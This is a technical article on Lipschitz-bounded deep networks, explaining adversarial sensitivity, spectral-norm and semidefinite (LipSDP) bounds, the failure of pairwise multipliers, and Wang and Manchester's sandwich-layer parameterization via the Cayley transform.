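# Lipschitz-bounded deep networks and the sandwich layer

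## Input sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz-bounded deep network (LBDN) is a feed-forward neural network whose output can never change by more than a chosen multiple of the change in its input. The designer fixes that multiple, written $\gamma$, before training. A formula computes the network's weights from its trainable parameters so that the limit holds whatever values the parameters take. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, introduced this construction and a modular version of it, the sandwich layer, which can be used in a network like an ordinary layer. Such limits matter for image classifiers that someone may try to fool, and for robot controllers whose stability proofs need a known bound on how much a learned component's output can change with its input. Lipschitz bounds are named after the German mathematician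 Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down a condition of this type in an 1864 study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. In an image it can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran an optimiser on the pixels instead of the weights to find the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found such a perturbation for every sample they tried, in every network they studied.

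Random noise is far less harmful than computed distortions. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that range from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% right. Computed distortions of about 0.06 per pixel brought the accuracy to zero. Testing a network on noisy inputs therefore reveals little about its worst case, which a Lipschitz constant describes.

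### The network and its sensitivity

The networks in question turn an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y$ by the following steps:

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_{k+1} = \sigma(W_k z_k + b_k) \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, L-1, \qquad y = W_L z_L + b_L .$$

Each $W_k$ is a matrix of weights, and each $b_k$ is a vector of constants called biases. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on every entry separately, and the entries of $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are the hidden units. In an image classifier, $x$ lists the pixel values and $y$ holds one score per class.

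In these equations, an LBDN's output depends only on the current input. *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (Barbara, Revay and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software package from the same Sydney group, therefore describes the LBDN as "memoryless". It presents the LBDN as a feed-forward special case of the recurrent equilibrium network, an older model that keeps an internal state from one time step to the next.

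To speak of the size of a change, one needs a distance. Here it is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared differences, written $\|\cdot\|$. A number $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound of a function $f$ when every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ obeys the inequality

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le \gamma \, \|x - x'\| .$$

The smallest $\gamma$ for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. Suppose $\gamma = 2$, and one pixel changes by 0.06 and another by 0.08. The input moves by $\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.08^2} = 0.1$, so the output can move by at most 0.2, though it may move much less. The same limit applies to every starting image, including those unlike anything in the training data, and to every direction of change.

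Every network of the form above has a finite Lipschitz constant. By contrast, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), reports that the attention layers in the transformers behind large language models generally have no finite Lipschitz constant, because their sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

The weight matrix $W$ is one of two things that determine how sensitive a single layer is. The bias cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the effect of $W$ depends on how much it can stretch the difference between two inputs. The largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector is its spectral norm, written $\|W\|$, which equals its largest singular value. A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1/3 has spectral norm 3, even though it shrinks vectors along the second axis.

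The other ingredient is the activation function. LBDNs require it to be slope-restricted, which means that the slope between any two different points $a$ and $b$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$0 \le \frac{\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)}{a - b} \le 1 .$$

The upper limit prevents the activation from enlarging a difference, and the lower limit prevents it from reversing one. The ReLU function, $\max(0, a)$, meets both limits, as does the hyperbolic tangent. So does the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4 (Luo and colleagues correct an earlier figure of 1). GELU and Swish, two popular smooth alternatives, exceed the upper limit, with steepest slopes of about 1.13 and 1.1 respectively, according to the same survey. Dividing each function by its steepest slope fixes this, but both still violate the lower limit because they slope slightly downwards over part of the negative range.

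### Multiplying the layers' norms

The two ingredients give a bound for the whole network almost at once. Take two vectors $z$ and $z'$ that enter the same hidden layer. Since the activation cannot enlarge a difference,

$$\|\sigma(Wz + b) - \sigma(Wz' + b)\| \le \|W(z - z')\| \le \|W\| \, \|z - z'\| .$$

Each layer thus enlarges a difference by at most its spectral norm, and the layers act one after another, so the product $\|W_0\| \, \|W_1\| \cdots \|W_L\|$ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues derived this bound in the same paper and applied it to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their bounds for its eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the product of all eight is roughly 790,000. They cautioned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial perturbations exist.

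The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1/3, the next layer multiplies them by 1/3 and 3, and there is a ReLU between the layers. Both spectral norms are 3, so their product is 9. But the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, so the whole network computes $(\max(0, x_1), \max(0, x_2))$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

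The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if the activation after each layer carries the direction that layer stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) calculates how much the product overestimates the constant in an idealised case, where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Each activation layer then adds a factor of about $\pi$ to the overestimate, so with five weight matrices and four activation layers, the product is about a hundred times too large.

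They also trained real networks to measure the gap. These had only two inputs and 20 units in each hidden layer, so a fine grid search over the input plane could find nearly the steepest point. The table compares the result with the product and with SeqLip, their refinement of the product, which examines neighbouring layers in pairs and so accounts for part of the misalignment.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip bound | Largest sensitivity found by grid search | Search result ÷ product |
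|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 20% |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 5.3% |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 0.09% |

The true sensitivity hardly grows between four and seven layers, while the product grows ninefold. At ten layers the product is more than a thousand times too large, and even SeqLip overshoots by a factor of about 140.

The table lists upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The upper bounds are proven and hold for every pair of inputs. A search provides each lower bound by finding one place where the network's output is highly sensitive to its input. The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the sensitivity there, and may be larger. Tightness is the lower bound divided by the upper bound, a measure Wang and Manchester use for their own networks. If the proven upper bound is 2 and the search finds a sensitivity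 of 1.8, the tightness is 90% and the true constant lies between 1.8 and 2.

High tightness shows that the certified bound is close to the true Lipschitz constant, but low tightness may reflect either a loose bound or a poor search. In the ten-layer network above, simulated annealing, a randomised search method, reached only 5.77, while the grid search reached 17.1. A grid is impossible with hundreds of inputs, so researchers use methods that resemble adversarial attacks. The Sydney group used such methods in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020), a forerunner of the LBDN, and reported small gaps between the certified bounds and the lower bounds from the attacks.

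### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly would remove the guesswork, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that this is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an output layer. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is hard even for a network whose output is a single number, the sum of $n$ hidden units $\max(0, w_j \cdot x)$. Around a given input, some units are on and the others are off, and the gradient of the output is the sum of the vectors $w_j$ for the units that are on. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum. If the vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so finding the constant means finding the subset of vectors with the longest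 sum. Adding vectors one at a time can miss this subset, because a vector that lengthens one sum may partly cancel another. For 100 units there are about $10^{30}$ subsets. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard by reducing to it the maximisation of a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) later extended the hardness result from Euclidean distance to all $p$-norms in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For networks with three or more layers, approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. They also showed that the brute-force method, which lists all the regions on which the network is linear, is essentially the best possible under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The exponent in its running time grows with the number of inputs,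 so it is practical for a network with two inputs but not for one that takes a 784-pixel image. Their proof left open the Euclidean case for networks with only positive output weights, and *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) showed that this case is hard in the same sense.

Every fast method of bounding the Lipschitz constant of arbitrary networks must therefore be very loose on some of them. But these theorems concern the worst case, and a designer can choose to train only networks for which a good bound is easy to prove.

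### Measuring, penalising and building in

Researchers use Lipschitz bounds in three ways, which differ in when the bound enters.

The Lipschitz constant of a trained network can be estimated by multiplying the spectral norms of its layers. This product is quick to compute, because a short iteration that repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose converges to the spectral norm. Tighter estimates are possible, notably with a semidefinite condition that examines all the layers together, but this takes much more computation. Measuring the constant doesn't reduce it, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. For one set of AlexNet weights, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36 million. Their refinement lowered the estimate to about 5 million, which is still far too large to be useful, and they could not say how close either figure was to the true constant.

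One can instead penalise sensitivity during training, as Szegedy and colleagues already suggested. Brau and colleagues describe a well-known version, Parseval networks, which add the term $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ to the training loss for each layer, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The term is zero exactly when the columns of $W$ are orthonormal, and the spectral norm is then 1. But the ordinary loss pulls the weights away from orthonormality, and $\beta$ only sets how strongly the penalty counteracts this. The trained weights end up only close to orthonormal, so anyone who wants a guarantee still has to compute their spectral norms.

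In an LBDN, the optimiser adjusts unconstrained parameters, and a fixed formula converts them into weights that satisfy the Lipschitz bound. The simplest such formula is $W = V / \|V\|$, which gives $W$ a spectral norm of 1 for any non-zero matrix $V$. A network made of these layers has a Lipschitz bound of 1 at every step of training, with no penalty to tune and nothing to check afterwards. However, the proof still relies on the product of norms. If the true constant is far below 1, as the table suggests it will often be in a deep network, the constraint has restricted the network more than the bound required.

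Wang and Manchester avoid much of this loss by constraining neighbouring layers jointly, so that one layer may amplify a difference if the layers around it compensate. In one of their curve-fitting experiments, the network had a proven Lipschitz bound of 1 even though the product of its layers' spectral norms was 65.9. Requiring that product to be at most 1 would have ruled the network out.

The designer chooses $\gamma$. Barbara and colleagues set it to 5 in a tutorial example, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units, and warn that too small a value limits what the network can learn. In a classifier, a small $\gamma$ and a wide gap between the highest class score and the next together guarantee that no sufficiently small attack can change the predicted class, because the scores cannot move far enough for another class to overtake the highest.

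## The semidefinite condition that proves the bound

The product of spectral norms uses one number from each layer and ignores the directions in which the layer stretches. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) kept the whole weight matrices and arranged them in one large symmetric matrix. They proved that $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound of the network whenever this large matrix passes a test on its eigenvalues. Their method, LipSDP, searches for the smallest $\gamma$ for which the matrix passes. It uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The LBDN and its sandwich layers are based on the same test.

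### From one activation to the whole network

Run the network on two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two runs. Each hidden unit $i$ receives a number $v_i$ and outputs $z_i = \sigma(v_i)$. Since $\sigma$ is slope-restricted, $\Delta z_i = s_i \Delta v_i$ for some $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and therefore

$$\Delta z_i (\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) = s_i (1 - s_i) (\Delta v_i)^2 \ge 0 .$$

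Control theorists call this inequality an incremental quadratic constraint, "incremental" because it compares two runs. The activation function no longer appears in the inequality, so anything derived from it holds for every slope-restricted activation.

Each unit's inequality stays true if we multiply it by a positive number $\lambda_i$. These numbers form the multiplier $\Lambda$, a diagonal matrix with one entry for each hidden unit. Let $\Lambda_k$ be the part for the units that receive their input through $W_k$. The biases cancel, so the inputs of those units change by $W_k \Delta z_k$. Adding up all the weighted inequalities, with a factor of 2 for convenience, gives

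$$S = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \Delta z_{k+1}^\top \Lambda_k \left( W_k \Delta z_k - \Delta z_{k+1} \right) \ge 0 .$$

The aim is to show that $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma \|\Delta x\|$. Since $S$ is never negative, it is enough to show that $\gamma \|\Delta x\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta y\|^2$ is at least $S$. Both sides are quadratic in the changes, so one symmetric matrix can hold the whole comparison. In Wang and Manchester's arrangement it is

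$$H = \begin{bmatrix} \gamma I & -W_0^\top \Lambda_0 & & & \\ -\Lambda_0 W_0 & 2\Lambda_0 & -W_1^\top \Lambda_1 & & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & \ddots & \\ & & -\Lambda_{L-1} W_{L-1} & 2\Lambda_{L-1} & -W_L^\top \\ & & & -W_L & \gamma I \end{bmatrix} .$$

All the blank blocks are zero. The matrix is block-tridiagonal because each layer receives input only from the layer before it.

To see how $H$ encodes the comparison, stack the changes into one vector $q = (\Delta x, \Delta z_1, \dots, \Delta z_L, \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\Delta y)$ and compute $q^\top H q$. The two corner blocks contribute $\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta y\|^2$. The two blocks with $W_L$ contribute $-\tfrac{2}{\gamma}\|\Delta y\|^2$, because $W_L \Delta z_L = \Delta y$. The remaining blocks add up to $-S$. In total,

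$$q^\top H q = \gamma \|\Delta x\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma} \|\Delta y\|^2 - S .$$

If $H$ has no negative eigenvalue (written $H \succeq 0$), then $q^\top H q \ge 0$ for every vector $q$. Therefore $\gamma \|\Delta x\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta y\|^2 \ge S \ge 0$, so $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma \|\Delta x\|$.

The semidefinite condition is that some positive diagonal $\Lambda$ makes $H \succeq 0$. One such $\Lambda$ proves the bound for all pairs of inputs. If no $\Lambda$ works for a given $\gamma$, the network may still have a Lipschitz constant below $\gamma$, but this method cannot prove it. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels, two hidden layers of 64 units and ten class scores, $H$ has 922 rows and $\Lambda$ has 128 adjustable diagonal entries.

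### Two worked examples

For a network with one hidden layer, we can eliminate the two corner blocks of $H$. The condition becomes

$$2\Lambda - \tfrac{1}{\gamma} \left( \Lambda W_0 W_0^\top \Lambda + W_1^\top W_1 \right) \succeq 0 .$$

Take $W_0 = \mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$, with a ReLU between them. As in the earlier example with factors of 3, the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, so the true constant is 1, while the product of the norms is 4. Every matrix in the condition is diagonal, so the condition splits into a separate inequality for each unit. A unit with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $c$ requires

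$$\gamma \ge \tfrac12 \left( \lambda a^2 + c^2 / \lambda \right) .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = |c|/|a|$, where it equals $|ac|$. Setting $\lambda_1 = \tfrac14$ and $\lambda_2 = 4$ therefore gives the bound $\gamma = 1$ for both units, and this bound is exact.

If both units had to share one $\lambda$, the best choice would be 1, and the bound would rise to 2.125. Fazlyab and colleagues offer LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per unit, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer, which makes it faster but looser.

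The condition does much worse on a network that uses two ReLUs to reproduce its input:

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x .$$

Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are the outgoing weights. Multiplying the condition on both sides by the vector $(1, -1)$ and writing $s = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ gives $2s \ge (s^2 + 4)/\gamma$, or

$$\gamma \ge \frac{s}{2} + \frac{2}{s} .$$

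The right-hand side is at least 2 for any choice of multipliers. The product of the spectral norms, $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2$, is also 2, so the semidefinite condition gives no tighter bound than this product.

The bound is loose because the inequalities constrain each unit separately. They allow both units to have slope 1 at once, in which case raising $x$ by 1 would raise the output by 2. In the real network, one unit is on only for positive $x$ and the other only for negative $x$. But this depends on the biases, which do not appear in $H$. Adding a bias of 1 to each unit gives $\max(0, x+1) - \max(0, 1-x)$, which has slope 2 between $-1$ and 1. Since both networks have the same $H$, no valid test based on $H$ alone can give a bound below 2 for either.

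More generally, the condition can never give a bound below $\|W_L \cdots W_0\|$. The identity function is slope-restricted, so any $\gamma$ that satisfies the condition must also bound the Lipschitz constant of the linear network $W_L \cdots W_0$.

Fazlyab and colleagues treated this norm as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant of a network with its activations in place, but it can exceed that constant. In the two-ReLU network, $\|W_1 W_0\|$ is 2 and the true constant is 1. They tested classifiers with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to at least 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and another method, CPLip, and its bounds came close to the norm. This shows that the bounds were close to the best the condition could give, but it does not support their conclusion that the bounds almost equalled the true constants.

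### Why the multiplier must be diagonal

The 2019 paper also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds an inequality for every pair of hidden units. All the units apply the same function $\sigma$, so Fazlyab and colleagues reasoned that the difference between two units should obey the same rule as a single unit:

$$(\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j) \left[ (\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j) - (\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j) \right] \ge 0 .$$

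Adding these inequalities to the sum gives $\Lambda$ off-diagonal entries. For $n$ hidden units, the solver can then adjust on the order of $n^2$ numbers instead of $n$, and can reach lower values of $\gamma$.

However, the pairwise inequality is false. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a small counterexample in which the input of one ReLU moves from −1.5 to 0 and that of another moves from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1, so the left-hand side of the inequality is $(-1)(0.5 + 1) = -1.5$.

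They also gave a network for which LipSDP-Network produces an absurd bound. It has two tanh units and computes

$$f(x) = \tanh(x + 1) - \tanh(x - 1) - 0.5 ,$$

which stays within 0.085 of the cosine function between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its slope reaches about 0.93. Both units have the same incoming weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The pairwise inequality then reduces to $-(\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2)^2 \ge 0$, which is possible only if the two outputs also change by the same amount. Since $f$ depends only on the difference between them, the output would never change at all. LipSDP-Network accordingly accepts any positive $\gamma$ for this network, however small.

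*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* explains where the reasoning fails. Two units may apply the same function to their inputs, but the change in a unit's output also depends on where it starts:

$$\Delta z_i = \sigma(v_i + \Delta v_i) - \sigma(v_i) .$$

Units with the same activation function can respond differently to the same change in input. If a ReLU's input increases by 1, its output doesn't change when the input starts at −1.5, but increases by 1 when the input starts at 0. The original proof shifted each unit's activation function to that unit's own starting point, then applied a lemma that holds only if all units share one function, which is generally not true after the shift.

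With a diagonal multiplier, the proof doesn't require comparing one unit with another. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer use diagonal multipliers, so both are valid. The comparisons with SeqLip and CPLip used only these two versions, so they are valid too. The LBDN also uses a diagonal multiplier.

### Other activation functions

The same derivation works for activations whose slope lies between other limits, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The inequality for each unit becomes

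$$(\Delta z_i - \alpha \Delta v_i)(\beta \Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0 .$$

For the sigmoid, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = \tfrac14$. Using these limits instead of 0 and 1 divides the bound for a single hidden unit by four.

In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) apply the general form to residual blocks, in which a skip connection carries the input past several inner layers to the output. The skip connection adds non-zero blocks in two corners of the matrix, so the matrix is no longer tridiagonal and the condition is harder to satisfy by a formula.

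A separate inequality for each unit is not enough for activations that mix several units, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Fazlyab and colleagues note that softmax satisfies the quadratic inequality as a whole vector, provided that all its entries share one multiplier.

GroupSort is another. Luo and colleagues describe it as dividing a layer's units into groups and sorting the values within each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks like these functions because sorting only rearranges the values, so it does not shrink the gradients that pass back through the layer during training, whereas a ReLU that is off blocks them completely.

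Sorting violates the inequality for individual units. Suppose the inputs to a pair change from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$. The sorted outputs change from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, so the second output rises by 1 although the second input has not moved. Two other facts can replace the inequality. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, and it preserves the sum of their entries. For each group this gives

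$$\|\Delta v\|^2 - \|\Delta z\|^2 \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \textstyle\sum_i \Delta z_i = \sum_i \Delta v_i .$$

Both statements can be put in quadratic form, weighted and added to $S$ like the others. For fixed network weights, the condition is still linear in $\gamma$ and the multipliers, so a semidefinite solver can handle it. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, also acts on several values at once. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles convolutional networks with max pooling by giving each layer its own matrix condition.

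### Computing the bound for a trained network

For fixed weights, finding the best bound is a convex problem. The entries of $H$ depend linearly on $\gamma$ and $\Lambda$, so if two choices of $(\gamma, \Lambda)$ satisfy the condition, their average does too. A solver therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The difficulty is the size of the matrix. Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times for networks with one hidden layer, on a nine-core processor:

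| Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron (seconds) | LipSDP-Layer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 18 |
| 2,000 | 201 | 146 |
| 3,000 | 735 | 473 |

LipSDP-Neuron takes seven times as long with 2,000 units as with 1,000. Bounding a network with 500 layers of 100 units took about 12 minutes, but this required cutting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. Each cut loses the information about how the layers on either side interact.

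The problem can be divided without this loss. Because $H$ links only neighbouring layers, it has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices with the same property, each covering two neighbouring layers. Wang and Manchester credit Xue and colleagues (2022) with using this fact to replace the large problem with many small ones. The small problems are still coupled, because neighbouring pieces share a layer and must use the same multipliers for it.

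Newer solvers, such as ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), go through the network one layer at a time and fix each layer's multipliers before moving to the next. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. They also describe EP-LipSDP, which recasts the semidefinite programme as an eigenvalue problem and keeps the optimal bound.

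*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the layer-by-layer method to local bounds, which hold only for inputs in a chosen region. It finds each layer's multipliers by solving a small semidefinite problem or, faster still, from a closed formula. The paper proves that a suitable choice exists at every layer. Local bounds can be much tighter because many units use only part of their range of slopes within the region. If we restrict the two-ReLU network to positive inputs, one unit always has slope 1 and the other slope 0, so the bound falls from 2 to 1.

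*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) takes a more drastic shortcut, splitting the condition into independent problems, one for each layer. The resulting bound is the product of the spectral norms, although the paper equates it with the LipSDP bound. For the network with $W_0 = \mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$, this shortcut gives 4, while LipSDP gives 1. The paper also uses random projections to shrink each layer's problem further, but the bound then holds only with high probability.

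### Training under the condition

During training, the weights are also unknowns, so $H$ is no longer linear in the unknowns because it contains the products $\Lambda_k W_k$.

The set of admissible weights is not convex, even for a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. With incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $c$, the weights are admissible for $\gamma = 1$ when $|ac| \le 1$. The pairs $(4, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14, 4)$ both qualify, but their average, $(2.125, 2.125)$, has a product of about 4.5 and does not. For any fixed $\lambda$, the admissible pairs fill an ellipse, which is convex. But $(4, \tfrac14)$ requires $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{16}$ and $(\tfrac14, 4)$ requires $\lambda = 16$, and the full admissible set is the union of the ellipses for all values of $\lambda$.

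Pauli, Koch and colleagues kept $\Lambda$ fixed during training, which restricts the search to one such convex set. They chose $\Lambda$ by training an ordinary network and running the LipSDP test on it. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient descent adjusts one copy to fit the data, a semidefinite solver adjusts the other to lower the Lipschitz bound, and a penalty pulls the two copies together.

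On MNIST, with images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and a single hidden layer of 50 units, this lowered the bound from 96.6 to 8.74, while accuracy fell only from 96.65% to 96.45%. A network with ordinary weight decay and a similar bound of 9.49 reached only 90.58%. The tighter bound thus allowed a much more accurate classifier, but training took 2,566 seconds instead of 56. On a two-dimensional toy problem with 20 hidden units, training time rose by a similar factor, from 12.6 to 531 seconds.

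$\Lambda$ does not have to be fixed. If the unknowns are $\Lambda_k$ and the product $\hat W_k = \Lambda_k W_k$, then $H$ is linear in them, and the admissible set is convex again. The weights follow from $W_k = \Lambda_k^{-1} \hat W_k$. The training loss remains non-convex, as it is for any neural network, but standard methods can handle the constraint in this form.

Projection and barrier functions are the two usual ways to keep gradient descent inside such a set. Projection moves the unknowns back to the nearest admissible point whenever a step leaves the set, which requires solving a semidefinite problem each time. A barrier function is an extra term in the loss that grows without limit as $H$ approaches the edge of the set. The optimiser then has to factorise $H$ at every step and keep its steps short enough to stay inside the set.

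Both methods become too slow even for fairly small networks. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* put the limit at roughly 100 hidden units in 2020, and Wang and Manchester put it at roughly 1,000 in 2023. One LipSDP-Neuron solve for 1,000 units took 28 seconds. If each projection took as long, a training run with 10,000 projections would spend more than three days on them. Solvers that certify a finished network in seconds or minutes help little, because training needs admissible weights after every step. Wang and Manchester therefore drop the constraint and compute the weights from a factorisation of $H$ that rules out negative eigenvalues.

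## Turning the condition into free parameters

A matrix of the form $PP^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, because $q^\top PP^\top q = \|P^\top q\|^2 \ge 0$ for every vector $q$. If we fill $P$ with free numbers, set $H = PP^\top$ and read the network's weights off the blocks of $H$, the network automatically satisfies the semidefinite condition. Wang and Manchester build the LBDN this way. Their construction is a direct parameterization, a differentiable map from unconstrained numbers to weights that always satisfy the condition. The optimiser changes only the unconstrained numbers, so ordinary gradient descent works without projections or barrier functions.

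However, $P$ cannot be arbitrary. For $H$ to describe a layered network with a valid multiplier, most of its blocks must be zero and the blocks $2\Lambda_k$ must be diagonal. For most choices of $P$, the product $PP^\top$ has neither property.

### The shape of the factor

Wang and Manchester get the zero blocks by giving $P$ non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and directly below it:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} D_{-1} & & & \\ -V_0 & D_0 & & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & \\ & & -V_L & D_L \end{bmatrix} .$$

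Two block rows of $P$ overlap only if they are neighbours, so $PP^\top$ is block-tridiagonal, like $H$. Its blocks below the diagonal are $-V_k D_{k-1}^\top$. Setting them equal to the corresponding blocks of $H$ gives

$$\Lambda_k W_k = V_k D_{k-1}^\top \ \text{ for } k < L, \qquad W_L = V_L D_{L-1}^\top .$$

These equations do not restrict $V_k$ and $D_k$. They simply define the weights. The restriction comes from the diagonal blocks, which require

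$$V_k V_k^\top + D_k D_k^\top = 2\Lambda_k \ \text{ for } 0 \le k < L .$$

The right-hand side is diagonal, but arbitrary matrices on the left would produce off-diagonal entries. These entries would correspond to a multiplier that links pairs of hidden units. Such multipliers rely on a pairwise inequality that is false, so a network built with them could exceed its claimed Lipschitz bound.

Each hidden unit has one row in the combined matrix $[V_k \ \ D_k]$. The equation says that the rows of different units are orthogonal, and that the row of unit $i$ has squared length $2\lambda_i$. We can therefore choose the directions and the lengths separately:

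$$V_k = \sqrt2\, \Psi_k B_k, \qquad D_k = \sqrt2\, \Psi_k A_k, \qquad A_k A_k^\top + B_k B_k^\top = I .$$

Here $\Psi_k = \mathrm{diag}(e^{d_k})$ for a free vector $d_k$, and the exponential keeps every diagonal entry positive. The diagonal block becomes $2\Psi_k^2$, so the multiplier is $\Lambda_k = \Psi_k^2$. The optimiser therefore adjusts the multiplier together with the weights.

The two corner blocks of $H$ are $\gamma I$, so the ends of $P$ need a different scale, with $D_{-1} = \sqrt\gamma\, I$, $V_L = \sqrt\gamma\, B_L$ and $D_L = \sqrt\gamma\, A_L$.

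### Orthonormal rows from the Cayley transform

It remains to produce matrices $A$ and $B$ with $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$ from free numbers. The Cayley transform does this. In its classical form it turns a skew-symmetric matrix, one with $S^\top = -S$, into an orthogonal matrix. LBDNs use an extended version for rectangular matrices. For a free square matrix $X$ and a free rectangular matrix $Y$, let

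$$Z = X - X^\top + Y^\top Y, \qquad A^\top = (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z), \qquad B^\top = -2Y(I+Z)^{-1} .$$

The inverse always exists. For any non-zero vector $v$, the skew-symmetric part $X - X^\top$ contributes nothing to $v^\top Z v$, so

$$v^\top (I+Z) v = \|v\|^2 + \|Yv\|^2 > 0 ,$$

and $I + Z$ cannot send $v$ to zero.

To verify that the rows are orthonormal, note that the skew-symmetric part also cancels in the sum $Z + Z^\top = 2Y^\top Y$. The matrices $(I+Z)^{-1}$ and $I-Z$ commute, so we can move the inverse to the right in the formula for $A^\top$ and obtain

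$$AA^\top + BB^\top = (I+Z)^{-\top} \left[ (I-Z)^\top (I-Z) + 4Y^\top Y \right] (I+Z)^{-1} .$$

The first term in the brackets expands to $I - Z - Z^\top + Z^\top Z$, and the second equals $2(Z + Z^\top)$. Their sum is $I + Z + Z^\top + Z^\top Z = (I+Z)^\top(I+Z)$. The outer inverses cancel this product and leave $I$.

For a single unit with a single input, $X$ drops out and $Z = Y^2$. Then

$$A = \frac{1 - Y^2}{1 + Y^2}, \qquad B = \frac{-2Y}{1 + Y^2} .$$

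As $Y$ runs through the real numbers, the point $(A, B)$ traces the unit circle except for $(-1, 0)$, which it approaches as $Y$ grows without limit. Similarly, in the matrix version, $A$ can never have the eigenvalue $-1$.

Some orthogonal layers also use the Cayley transform, but they apply it to the weight matrix itself. In an LBDN, the orthonormal matrix is an intermediate result, and the weights computed from it can have any spectral norm.

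### The weight formula

Inserting $V_k$, $D_{k-1}$ and $\Lambda_k$ into the equation for the weights gives

$$W_k = 2\, \Psi_k^{-1} B_k A_{k-1}^\top \Psi_{k-1} \ \text{ for } 1 \le k \le L-1 .$$

The first and last weight matrices contain the chosen bound:

$$W_0 = \sqrt{2\gamma}\, \Psi_0^{-1} B_0, \qquad W_L = \sqrt{2\gamma}\, B_L A_{L-1}^\top \Psi_{L-1} .$$

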